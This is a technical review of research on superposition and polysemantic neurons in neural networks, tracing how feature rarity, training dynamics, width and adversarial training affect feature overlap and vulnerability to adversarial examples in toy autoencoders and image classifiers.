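Most of each new dimension goes to features that already have almost a full dimension to themselves. With a third dimension, the most important feature now has a full dimension and the next two gain the most space, but the network also starts representing the least important feature, which it had ignored. Five features still overlap, as many as with two dimensions, although each has more space. Separating all the features takes six dimensions. If the features had a kurtosis of 3 or less, the third dimension would go entirely to the third most important feature, and the features would not have overlapped in the first place.

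The autoencoder follows this pattern only roughly. Scherlis and colleagues compared the two networks and found that capacity rose smoothly with importance in their own network but stayed near ½ over a large range in the autoencoder. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The table therefore shows the order in which features gain capacity more reliably than how much they gain.

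In a real network, much depends on how many useful features there are. Elhage and colleagues expect any given feature to get its own neuron eventually if the network grows large enough, provided that features differ in importance. But they note that even an arbitrarily large network can have many features in superposition, because it represents additional, less important features as it grows. They left open whether the share of features in superposition shrinks, stays constant or grows with network size.

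### From monosemantic to polysemantic neurons at a fixed width

The autoencoder's bottleneck has no activation function, so it has no neurons that could count as polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network, with 40 ReLU neurons, to compute the absolute values of 100 features that could be positive or negative. If features don't share neurons, each absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons can serve only 20 features.

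When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons mixed features slightly. At 3%, a small number of neurons were highly polysemantic and held the less important features, while the rest stayed monosemantic. At 0.1%, all 40 were highly polysemantic. The width never changed, so the rarity of the features alone caused the shift. Two layers of equal width can therefore have completely different shares of polysemantic neurons. InceptionV1 fits this pattern, since its later layers detect rarer things and contain a larger share of polysemantic neurons.

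### The attack experiment

Elhage and colleagues also used the autoencoder to test their proposed link between superposition and adversarial examples. They added a small vector to the input, no longer than a tenth of the average length of an input vector.

They first searched for harmful changes to the input with gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly nudges the input in a direction that increases the error. This worked badly on very sparse data, because the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time and small nudges then have no effect. They therefore derived the changes mathematically. For each feature, the change that moves its reading furthest is proportional to its overlaps with all the features, including itself. They computed this change for every feature and used the one that increased the error most.

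As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely following the number of features per dimension. The definition of capacity suggests why. If all directions have length 1, an input change of size ε can shift the reading of feature i by up to ε/√Cᵢ before the ReLU. With no overlap, this maximum is ε. It is 1.41ε for a feature in an opposite pair and 1.58ε for one in a pentagon. In the opposite pair, the attacker reaches the maximum by raising one feature and lowering its partner by the same amount. The square of the maximum shift grows as 1/Cᵢ, the number of features per dimension.

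This is good evidence that interference creates openings for an attacker, but weaker evidence on whether extra dimensions would close them. The experiment increased superposition by making the features rarer, which changes the task as well as the overlap, and it did not vary the width. If vulnerability depends only on the number of features per dimension, widening a network that is still dropping features would not make it more robust, because it would pack just as many features into each new dimension. The attacker here can also change each feature directly, which is an unusual advantage. Later experiments on the same toy model include attacks on a classifier built on it and training to resist attacks.

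### Overlap that helps

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main findings about the autoencoder. The experiments establish that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that rare features encourage it. They cannot establish how many features a language model has to carry, how rare those are or how quickly their importance falls off, and these numbers decide whether extra width goes to new features or to old ones. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of neuron types to carry over to real networks, and were much less sure about the geometry. (They also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input.)

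The benefit of reducing overlap depends most on the assumption that features occur independently. Suppose two features always occur together with the same value f. A layer can store both in one dimension along the same direction with length 0.71, so that h = 1.41f. Each reading is then 0.71 × 1.41f = f, which is correct. Half of it comes from the feature's own signal and half from interference. Each feature has a capacity of ½, the same as in an opposite pair, but a second dimension would raise both capacities to 1 without improving accuracy.

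Real features are rarely tied together this tightly, but many are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the features were still known but had realistic correlations. The network learned to use related words as evidence for each other. Given the word "Beatles" alone, it reproduced almost nothing, but in 81% of the test passages that contained the word, the surrounding words helped the network reproduce it better. When similar passages lacked the word, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. The drawback is that the network reproduces a word only weakly when it appears in an unusual context.

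Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlations between features affect how a network arranges them. Their networks put correlated features at right angles when there was room, side by side when there was less, and merged them into one direction when there was less still. Prieto and colleagues add that the number of dimensions also changes the kind of interference. They gave an autoencoder 12 artificial features with the correlations of the months of the year, so that neighbouring months tended to occur together. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle and used the overlap between neighbours to reconstruct them more accurately. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, each month had its own dimension and no longer overlapped with the others.

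Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours helpful overlap. Storing d features at full strength and filtering out the interference takes a total squared weight of about d, while pooling correlated features in m dimensions takes only about m. In the Wikipedia networks, words with related meanings clustered at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, so width alone did not determine how much related words overlapped.

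Both kinds of interference can occur in one layer. In a network with 800 dimensions, a purely linear reading recovered at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach that level. Groups of words also separated at different widths, with the months approaching right angles while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when each kind dominates, and their network is far simpler than a language model. But a fall in average overlap could come from removing either harmful or helpful interference, and distinguishing the two requires measuring accuracy separately.

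## Networks with room to spare whose neurons still mix features

A shortage of dimensions is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a layer can have many of them even when it has at least as many neurons as features. Two features can end up on the same neuron because both happened to be strongly connected to it when training began, which the paper calls incidental polysemanticity.

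### Collisions at the start of training

Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature has a slightly stronger link to one neuron than to the others. If training strengthens that link and removes the rest, the neuron ends up representing the feature. But two features can have their strongest link to the same neuron. In a layer of m neurons, the chance of this is 1/m for any given pair. Since d features form d(d − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of collisions is

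d(d − 1)/(2m)

The birthday problem works the same way. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, so two of the people probably share a birthday even though there are 365 possible birthdays.

In the network that Lecomte and colleagues studied, two features can stay on one neuron only if one uses positive activations and the other negative ones. This is true of half the collisions, which leaves about d²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formulas give:

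| Width (m) | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 25% |
| 512 | 64 | 32 | 6% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 | 0.006% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features at widths from 256 to 4,096, and the number of polysemantic neurons closely followed the formula. Doubling the width only halves that number. A network needs only 10,000 dimensions to give each of 10,000 features its own, but it needs about 25 million neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic ones down to one.

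### How training keeps two features on one neuron

The network is the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues without biases, and every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations. For each feature i, the loss is

(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + sum of ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² over every other feature j + λ × sum of the absolute entries of wᵢ

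where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hidden layer has no activation function, so without the penalty its axes would be arbitrary. With the penalty, it is cheapest to store each feature on a single neuron. A direction of length 1 costs λ if it lies along one axis and 16λ if it spreads evenly over 256 neurons.

Each feature's direction starts spread over all the neurons. The first term of the loss then lengthens it by increasing every entry in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every entry by the same fixed amount. An entry therefore grows only if it is larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²). Suppose a feature has entries of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons, and λ is 0.1. The squared length |wᵢ|² is 0.77 and the threshold is about 0.43, so the two larger entries grow and the smallest one shrinks. As the direction gets longer, the threshold rises and eventually exceeds the middle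 entry, leaving the feature on one neuron.

The remaining term of the loss penalises interference, but at first it does little to separate features that share a neuron. Random directions in a wide layer overlap only slightly, and training soon reduces the positive overlaps further. Two features with large entries on the same neuron therefore have little effect on each other until most of their other entries have disappeared. If their entries on the shared neuron then have the same sign, their dot product is positive, and training shrinks both entries until at least one disappears. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the outputs are correct and both features stay on the neuron.

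The result is again a pair of features stored as +1 and −1 on one neuron, but here the layer has free dimensions. At a width of 256, about 64 such pairs each share a neuron, which leaves about 64 neurons unused. Each paired feature has a capacity of ½, so these features overlap, unlike the rotated ones described earlier. The overlap is harmless on the training inputs because none of them contains both features of a pair.

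The result may therefore depend on how often features occur together. In a comment on *Incidental polysemanticity*, a reader predicted that if features were active independently, far fewer neurons would be polysemantic, and perhaps none. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this needed testing but argued that most unrelated features seldom occur together in practice. The pressure to separate rare features would also be weak. By the earlier calculation, if two features are each active 1% of the time, sharing a neuron adds only 0.0002 to the loss. For one of them to move to another neuron, a new entry would have to grow from zero against the L1 penalty.

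Few real networks use an L1 penalty on activations, but Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) reported in a later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. Because the cause lies in how training unfolds, they expected changes to training to reduce polysemanticity better than a much wider layer would. They suggested, for example, duplicating a polysemantic neuron, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy would take over one of the features.

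### Networks with the same loss and different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) tests how far changes to training can make neurons monosemantic. In its main task, a fixed random projection compresses 512 features into 64 dimensions. A layer of m ReLU neurons receives the result, and the network has to output the original 512 values. Inputs have 8 active features on average. The features already interfere in the 64-dimensional input, so adding neurons to the next layer cannot remove that overlap. A neuron counts as monosemantic if a single feature accounts for more than 99.9% of its total response when features are activated one at a time.

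The networks had 1,024 neurons for 512 features, enough for each feature to have its own. Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of the steps in training) reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold for counting as monosemantic.

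The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak false signals. In one network, these neurons responded only when their feature's strength exceeded about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, and interference therefore less likely, the threshold was about 0.3.

To steer training towards monosemantic neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1, so that no neuron was active, and let them decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off halfway through training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a similar or slightly lower loss. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well, although too strong a penalty raised the loss.

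In the experiment by Lecomte and colleagues, the same penalty that helps to keep features together also removes most of the mixing. Without it, every neuron in their network would respond to every feature. The penalty aligns features with neurons, which leaves only the collisions.

The negative starting bias was less reliable at producing monosemantic neurons on a harder task, computing absolute values. Some networks stayed largely polysemantic unless the learning rate was high or the biases decayed more slowly. The more monosemantic networks also had a lower loss on this task.

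Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, suggest that training so often ends in overlapping solutions because there are far more of them than non-overlapping ones. When they trained a network with 16 neurons on a logical formula with only eight clauses, it still assigned overlapping groups of neurons to the clauses. By a rough count, there are about 500 million ways to give each of eight clauses its own neuron out of 16. If each clause can use any four of the neurons, there are about 10²⁶ ways, nearly all of which involve overlaps, though many would not work well.

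### What extra neurons did, and what they cost

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. The loss fell as neurons were added until they outnumbered the features, and after that extra neurons mainly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. Some features gained a second neuron, which made their readings more accurate. A single ReLU neuron can cut off weak readings and then rise in a straight line, whereas two neurons together can produce an output that rises steeply once the feature is probably present and then follows its true value more closely.

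The share of monosemantic neurons peaked at one neuron per feature, although Jermyn and colleagues suspected that longer training would have raised it in the widest layers. With a negative starting bias, a large share of neurons became monosemantic even in layers with fewer neurons than features. These networks had a slightly higher loss than the more polysemantic ones at widths of 256 to 512, and a lower loss above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemantic neurons are how a network copes with having too few neurons. A shortage of neurons therefore still matters in these experiments, even though the training procedure can produce polysemantic neurons without one.

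Spare neurons also helped little when too many features were active at once. The networks gradually became more polysemantic as features became more frequent. When an average input had about 128 active features, twice the number of input dimensions, almost none of the layer's 1,024 neurons were monosemantic.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept 65 highly polysemantic neurons when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together, these neurons raise each output slightly, in proportion to how strongly its feature appears to be present. This makes the output more accurate because a weak reading sometimes comes from a feature that is present, so the best guess is slightly above zero, whereas a monosemantic neuron outputs exactly zero below its threshold. For the 64-dimensional input, this correction is a linear map that takes about 64 neurons, and more would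 not improve it.

Each extra neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the layer's width doubles its computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by keeping only a fixed, random set of connections in the layers. Even modest weight sparsity raised the loss so much that fully connected layers performed better for the same amount of computation.

### Other ways to get polysemantic neurons

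Lawrence Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition: features that do not line up with neurons, features that are not represented as directions, and representations without distinct features.

The rotated pair of features is a simple case of misalignment. Chan points out that the incentive to align features with neurons is small when features are rare. Misalignment then causes errors mainly on the few inputs that contain both features. Other influences on training, such as regularization or noise, may outweigh this small incentive.

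Some computations also naturally combine quantities that people think of as separate. To multiply x by y, a layer of ReLU neurons can approximate the two squares in

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A layer can multiply x and y by computing ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)². For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. Each neuron responds to x + y or x − y, so a researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron responds to both, even though the layer stores only two quantities and may have many neurons. If the researcher instead treated x + y and x − y as the features, the neurons would be monosemantic.

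A reader of Chan's post added that a neuron may represent a single concept that the researcher does not recognise. For example, a neuron that tracks the entropy of a gas would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two different gases, and would look polysemantic to someone who had not studied thermodynamics.

As evidence that some features are not straight directions, Chan cites work by the company Conjecture on InceptionV1, in which multiplying a layer's activations by a constant changed the meaning of the representation in later layers. If all features were straight directions, this scaling would make every feature stronger or weaker but would not change which ones were present. Chan still expects straight directions to account for most of what networks do.

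A network could also use a code in which no direction represents a feature. Ten neurons that are either on or off can give 1,024 items each a different binary number, and each neuron is on for 512 items that may have nothing in common. Theoretical constructions of such codes often need weights too extreme for ordinary training to produce. Chan thinks a network could learn something similar if it had to memorise a lot of data without patterns.

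Chan had not demonstrated any of these in a real network and thought superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of observed polysemantic neurons. Misaligned features, in particular, do not explain the clearest cases in language models, where a neuron responds strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

### Telling the causes apart

In 2023, Lecomte and colleagues asked whether most polysemantic neurons are incidental, and whether one could tell this from the trained network alone. Shi and colleagues gave no answer to either question in their September 2026 survey.

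Existing counts of hard-to-explain neurons do not separate the causes. Chan cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 explanations, fewer than 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. The other neurons may be polysemantic for any of the reasons above, or may follow a pattern that is hard to put into words.

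Some of the apparent mixing comes from the choice of test inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that measures of superposition in language models are distorted when inputs about different concepts share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers may simply be detecting the word. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it activates on inputs about two concepts and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour on both.

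Shi and colleagues say that to establish superposition, researchers would have to show that they can read more features from a layer than it has dimensions. Labels for individual neurons don't give the number of features or the angles between them.

Widening the layer distinguishes a shortage of dimensions from collisions more clearly in a toy model than in a trained network. With a fixed number of features d, polysemantic neurons could disappear once the width m reached d if a shortage of dimensions were the only cause. Collisions would leave about d/4 of them at that width, and their number would then fall only in proportion to 1/m. In a trained network, however, d is unknown and may grow with the width, so a slow decline could come from either cause. Polysemantic neurons that remain in a wider layer are therefore not evidence that the layer is still short of dimensions, or that the mixing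 does any harm.

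## Adversarial training and the number of features a network keeps

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, may reduce interference at a fixed width by leading the network to store fewer features. If the two features stored as +1 and −1 in one dimension are each present 5% of the time, the average squared error without attacks is 0.005 when they share the dimension and 0.05 when the network drops one. An attacker who can change any input by a vector of length ε can raise one shared feature and lower the other, which shifts a reading by 1.41ε and adds about 2ε² to the squared error. If the network has dropped one feature, the attacker can add only ε². With attacks on half of the training inputs, the average error is about 0.005 + ε² for sharing and 0.05 + ε²/2 for dropping, so dropping a feature gives the lower error once ε exceeds 0.3.

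Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training on their autoencoder. The training reduced superposition, but they needed attack vectors 80% as long as the input to eliminate it, and they did not pursue the idea.

### Vulnerability and features per dimension

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, returned to this autoencoder with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, from every feature always being active to each being active 10% of the time. They measured superposition by features per dimension, again estimated from the squared lengths of the directions. (The formula in their paper divides by 100, the number of features, but the measure requires the width, 20.)

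Superposition appeared when features were active less than about 59% of the time, close to the 57% calculated earlier for two equal features. Below that level, the networks stored features in opposite pairs over a range of sparsity levels. They packed features more densely once activity fell below about 25%.

The attacks were again a tenth as long as the average input. Elhage and colleagues had used the attack that moves a single output furthest, which is not necessarily the one that increases the total error most. Gorton and Lewis instead added a little noise, so that fewer ReLUs were stuck at zero, and took one step in the direction that increases the total error fastest. They compared each network with the one that had no superposition, which was trained on inputs in which every feature was always active.

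Vulnerability rose with features per dimension, but fell sharply where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this dip, and the formula for the largest possible shift in a reading does not predict it, since that shift grows steadily as capacity falls. The dip may depend on the kind of attack. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with the attack of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99, which is too high to allow much of a dip.

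Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because rarer features leave more ReLUs at zero, which makes attacks harder. Adversarial training is a better test because it can change superposition without changing the data.

### Fewer features or weaker ones

Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks over the same sparsity range, weighting clean and attacked inputs equally. At any given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the first set. Average interference between features in one robust network was about half that in a non-robust one. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the non-robust network but few in the robust one.

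The robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension, and their features formed much the same geometric shapes as before. Gorton and Lewis conclude that the overall level of superposition does not fully explain how vulnerable a network is, and conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

Shorter feature directions could also explain part of this. Shrinking every direction to 71% of its length halves all the dot products and the measured number of features per dimension, but drops no feature and changes no angle. An attack then shifts each reading half as far, but the true signal is also half as strong. Each feature's capacity stays the same, so no dimensions become free. Halved interference therefore does not by itself show that the network stores fewer features.

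In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) counted the dropped features in the same kind of autoencoder, treating a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one when each feature was active 22%, 20%, 12% or 10% of the time. This is evidence that features disappear rather than just weaken. The threshold is lenient, though, because a feature whose direction has length 0.1 counts as kept even though the network returns it at only 1% of its strength.

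Elimadi chose this range because adversarial training consistently led networks to drop more features within it. Outside it, both kinds of network dropped most features when features were active at least 30% of the time, and stored all of them when features were active 2% of the time or less. Adversarial training therefore does not reduce the number of features a network stores at every sparsity.

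### Which features disappear

To find out which features adversarial training removes, Elimadi built a second dataset, multiplying 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

Representing fewer features leaves more room for each one. With 20 dimensions, reducing the number of features from 100 to 30 lowers the minimum possible squared overlap per feature from 4 to 0.5 and raises the maximum possible average capacity from 0.2 to 0.67.

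However, the sizes of the features make the result almost inevitable. Elimadi's code keeps only values above the sparsity threshold, so when features are active 10% of the time, an active weak feature has a value between 0.18 and 0.2, and an active strong one between 5.4 and 6. An average input has a length of about 9.4, which makes the attack about 0.9 long, almost five times the largest value of a weak feature. The attacker can therefore erase any weak feature or make an absent one appear.

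The weak features also hardly affect the loss. They are 30 times weaker than the strong ones, so their squared errors are 900 times smaller. Leaving out all 70 raises the loss only about 8% as much as leaving out one strong feature. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features that an attack can overwrite and that contribute little to accuracy. It does not show what happens to features of intermediate strength.

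Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more than kept ones, and offers this as part of the reason why the network drops them. The measurement is doubtful. The formula in the paper produces a 20-by-20 table that compares hidden units, whereas comparing features requires a 100-by-100 table. This may be a misprint, but there are two further problems:

- Elimadi rescales the directions before measuring interference. A dropped feature whose direction is shorter than 0.01 then counts as much as a stored one, although it causes almost no interference in the network.
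- The measure adds up overlaps with their signs, so positive and negative overlaps cancel. A feature in an opposite pair scores −1, while leftover directions that point at random would average about 0. Dropped features could therefore score higher even if interference had nothing to do with their removal.

### Indirect evidence from an image classifier

Researchers often estimate the feature directions in a real network with a sparse autoencoder, a wide network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Other researchers had trained these versions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, either without adversarial attacks or with attacks of different strengths.

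Each sparse autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. For a given number of directions, the autoencoders reproduced a more robust classifier's activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition. A layer that stores more features also tends to have more of them active at once, and heavy overlap makes them harder to separate. They could think of no other change to the classifier that would lower the reconstruction error.

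But the error can also fall without any change in overlap. Suppose a layer stores all its features at right angles, and 16 equally strong ones are active at a time. An autoencoder that has one direction for each feature but can use only 8 at a time misses half of the squared length of the activations. If adversarial training reduced the number of active features to 10, the autoencoder would miss only a fifth, even though there was no overlap to reduce. Shi and colleagues also note that untested confounds limit what can be inferred from this error about the number of features or their interference.

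Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of the classifier, the average number rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack that takes many small steps, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. This could be because strong attacks exploit many features at once. Alternatively, an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more directions to describe any unusual activations. Adding random changes of the same size could test this.

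Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18. Their experiment therefore tests how robustness affects superposition, and cannot show that reducing superposition would make the classifier more robust.

### When the number of features rises

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. The measure again relies on a sparse autoencoder, but uses the activity of its directions instead of its error. For each direction, one adds up its activation over many inputs and divides by the total for all directions, which gives its share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

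F = exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ over all directions)

Four equally active directions give F = 4. If one direction accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the width m gives the measure of superposition. In toy autoencoders with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

The experiments used small fully connected and convolutional networks and a version of ResNet-18. The networks classified handwritten digits, items of clothing or objects in small photographs into 2 to 10 classes. The table shows how adversarial training changed F compared with ordinary training.

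| Network or task | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Digits or clothing, two classes | Rose, up to double |
| Digits or clothing, ten classes | Fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 neurons or filters | Fell at every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 neurons or 64 filters | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on photographs, early layers | Fell by up to 50% |
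| ResNet-18 on photographs, deep layers | Rose up to fourfold |

The paper's explanation is that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it withstand attacks when the task is simple, but has to concentrate on fewer features when the task is hard or the network is narrow. Narrowing ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width removed the rise in the deep layers, which fits this explanation.

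A simple calculation shows why more features could make a network harder to attack. Suppose a network tells two classes apart by one cue, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. An attacker who changes the cue by 1 reaches the boundary between the classes. If the network instead adds up four independent cues of the same size, the smallest change that reaches the boundary shifts each cue by 1 and has length 2. With n cues, the length is √n. The paper does not establish that the additional features work this way, and it leaves open whether they add to the old ones or replace them.

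A higher F also does not necessarily mean more interference. In the example with four directions, F rises from 2.6 to 4 if the network uses them more evenly, without any new feature or change of angle. As long as F stays below the width, more effective features can still fit without overlap. The absolute value of F also depends on the sparse autoencoder's settings, so the paper recommends using F only for comparisons.

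The evidence for the two regimes is uneven. The trend with width in ResNet-18 rests on four widths, and the average over layers gives more weight to layers with more parameters, mostly the deep ones, where F rose. With three classes, mild attacks during training often raised F and stronger ones lowered it, a pattern the paper has no explanation for. The statistical analysis also relates F to training attack strength rather than to each network's robust accuracy.

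These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis. Their autoencoder has to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, so it is short of room from the start. Unlike a classifier, it also has to reproduce a fixed set of independent features and cannot find additional cues for the same answer. Their ResNet18 has to learn ImageNet, a harder task than sorting small photographs into ten classes. The two papers also measure different properties of the sparse autoencoders, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the networks.

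### Real but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an older explanation of adversarial examples that does not involve superposition. It argues that images contain patterns that help predict the correct class but can be reversed by small changes to the image. Classifiers learn these patterns because training rewards any accurate cue, whether or not people can see it.

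Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

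In a harder version, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently misleading. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The small changes must therefore have contained information about the new class that also holds for ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also constructed images that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had considerable robust accuracy. This result supports their account, but it also fits the superposition account, because a network trained on data with fewer useful features has fewer to store.

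Other researchers found limits to the explanation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the experiment with random labels. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

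### How far the two accounts fit together

The two accounts use the word "feature" differently. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input, so a network's reading of a feature is itself a feature. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their ears and stores the ears along a direction that overlaps with many others. Its reading of "ears" is useful, but an attacker can change it through the overlapping features without altering the ears much. The reading is therefore non-robust by their definition, even though ears are a robust cue. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that one feature can be robust or fragile depending on whether it interferes with the directions that decide the class.

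Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such mixtures of a robust feature and useless fragile ones. They argue that mixtures cannot explain their experiment with wrong labels, because a network that learned from mixtures would do badly on ordinary images.

In the toy autoencoder, however, an attack that exploits interference also contains some of the real target feature. In the attack that moves the target's reading furthest, the target's share of the squared length equals its capacity. That share is 100% when the target overlaps with no other feature, half in an opposite pair, and a fifth when 100 features share 20 dimensions equally. A new network could learn from the target's part of the attack. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering part is informative too, because it consists of other useful features. This could help a new network that arranges its features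 in a similar way, but nobody has shown that either effect accounts for the 63.3%.

Elimadi combines the accounts into a causal chain, in which adversarial training removes fragile features, so the network keeps fewer features and has less superposition. But if the network becomes robust because it no longer relies on fragile features, the extra space may be only a by-product. One way to test this would be to give an ordinary network 100 dimensions for the same 30 strong and 70 weak features. If it learned to store them all at right angles, an attacker could still overwrite the weak features but could no longer use them to disturb the strong ones.

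## Widening the last layer of an image classifier

The attack experiments described so far varied how rare the features were, or trained networks on attacked inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) instead kept the features the same and added dimensions. They did this at the end of an image classifier, where a layer has to carry one feature for each class. They published a revised version with new experiments at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and the two versions differ on whether a wider layer makes the classifier harder to attack.

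### The best attack on a small classifier

Both versions begin with an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into d equal groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. A linear map compresses the list into m dimensions, and a second linear map turns the result into d scores. The network picks the class with the highest score. If m is smaller than d, the classes have to share dimensions.

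Write uᵢ for the direction along which the layer stores input xᵢ, and wⱼ for the direction that reads the score of class j. The activation vector is h = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + …, and the score of class j is wⱼ · h. An attacker who wants the network to mistake class s for class t has to raise the gap between their scores:

score of t − score of s = (wₜ − wₛ) · h

Adding a small amount δᵢ to each input changes this gap by

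δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + …, where gᵢ = uᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

This is the dot product of the list of changes with the list of g values. If the total length of the changes is limited, the dot product is largest when the two lists point the same way. The best attack therefore changes each input in proportion to its g value.

The trained networks represented inputs of each class along nearly the same direction used to compute that class's score. For an input of class j, g is therefore roughly wⱼ · wₜ − wⱼ · wₛ. If the class directions are all at right angles, this is zero for every class except s and t. If they overlap, the attacker also gains by changing inputs from other classes.

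For example, suppose that four classes with one input each share two dimensions, with their directions pointing east, north, west and south. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best attack changes the four inputs in the proportions −1, +1, +1 and −1:

| | Class 1 (east) | Class 2 (north) | Class 3 (west) | Class 4 (south) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
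| Attacked input | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Attacked score | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.38 | −0.42 |

Class 1 still has the largest input after the attack, but the network now picks class 2. Half of the shift in the gap between their scores comes from the inputs of classes 3 and 4. With four dimensions, each class could have its own, so the scores would equal the inputs and the same attack would fail.

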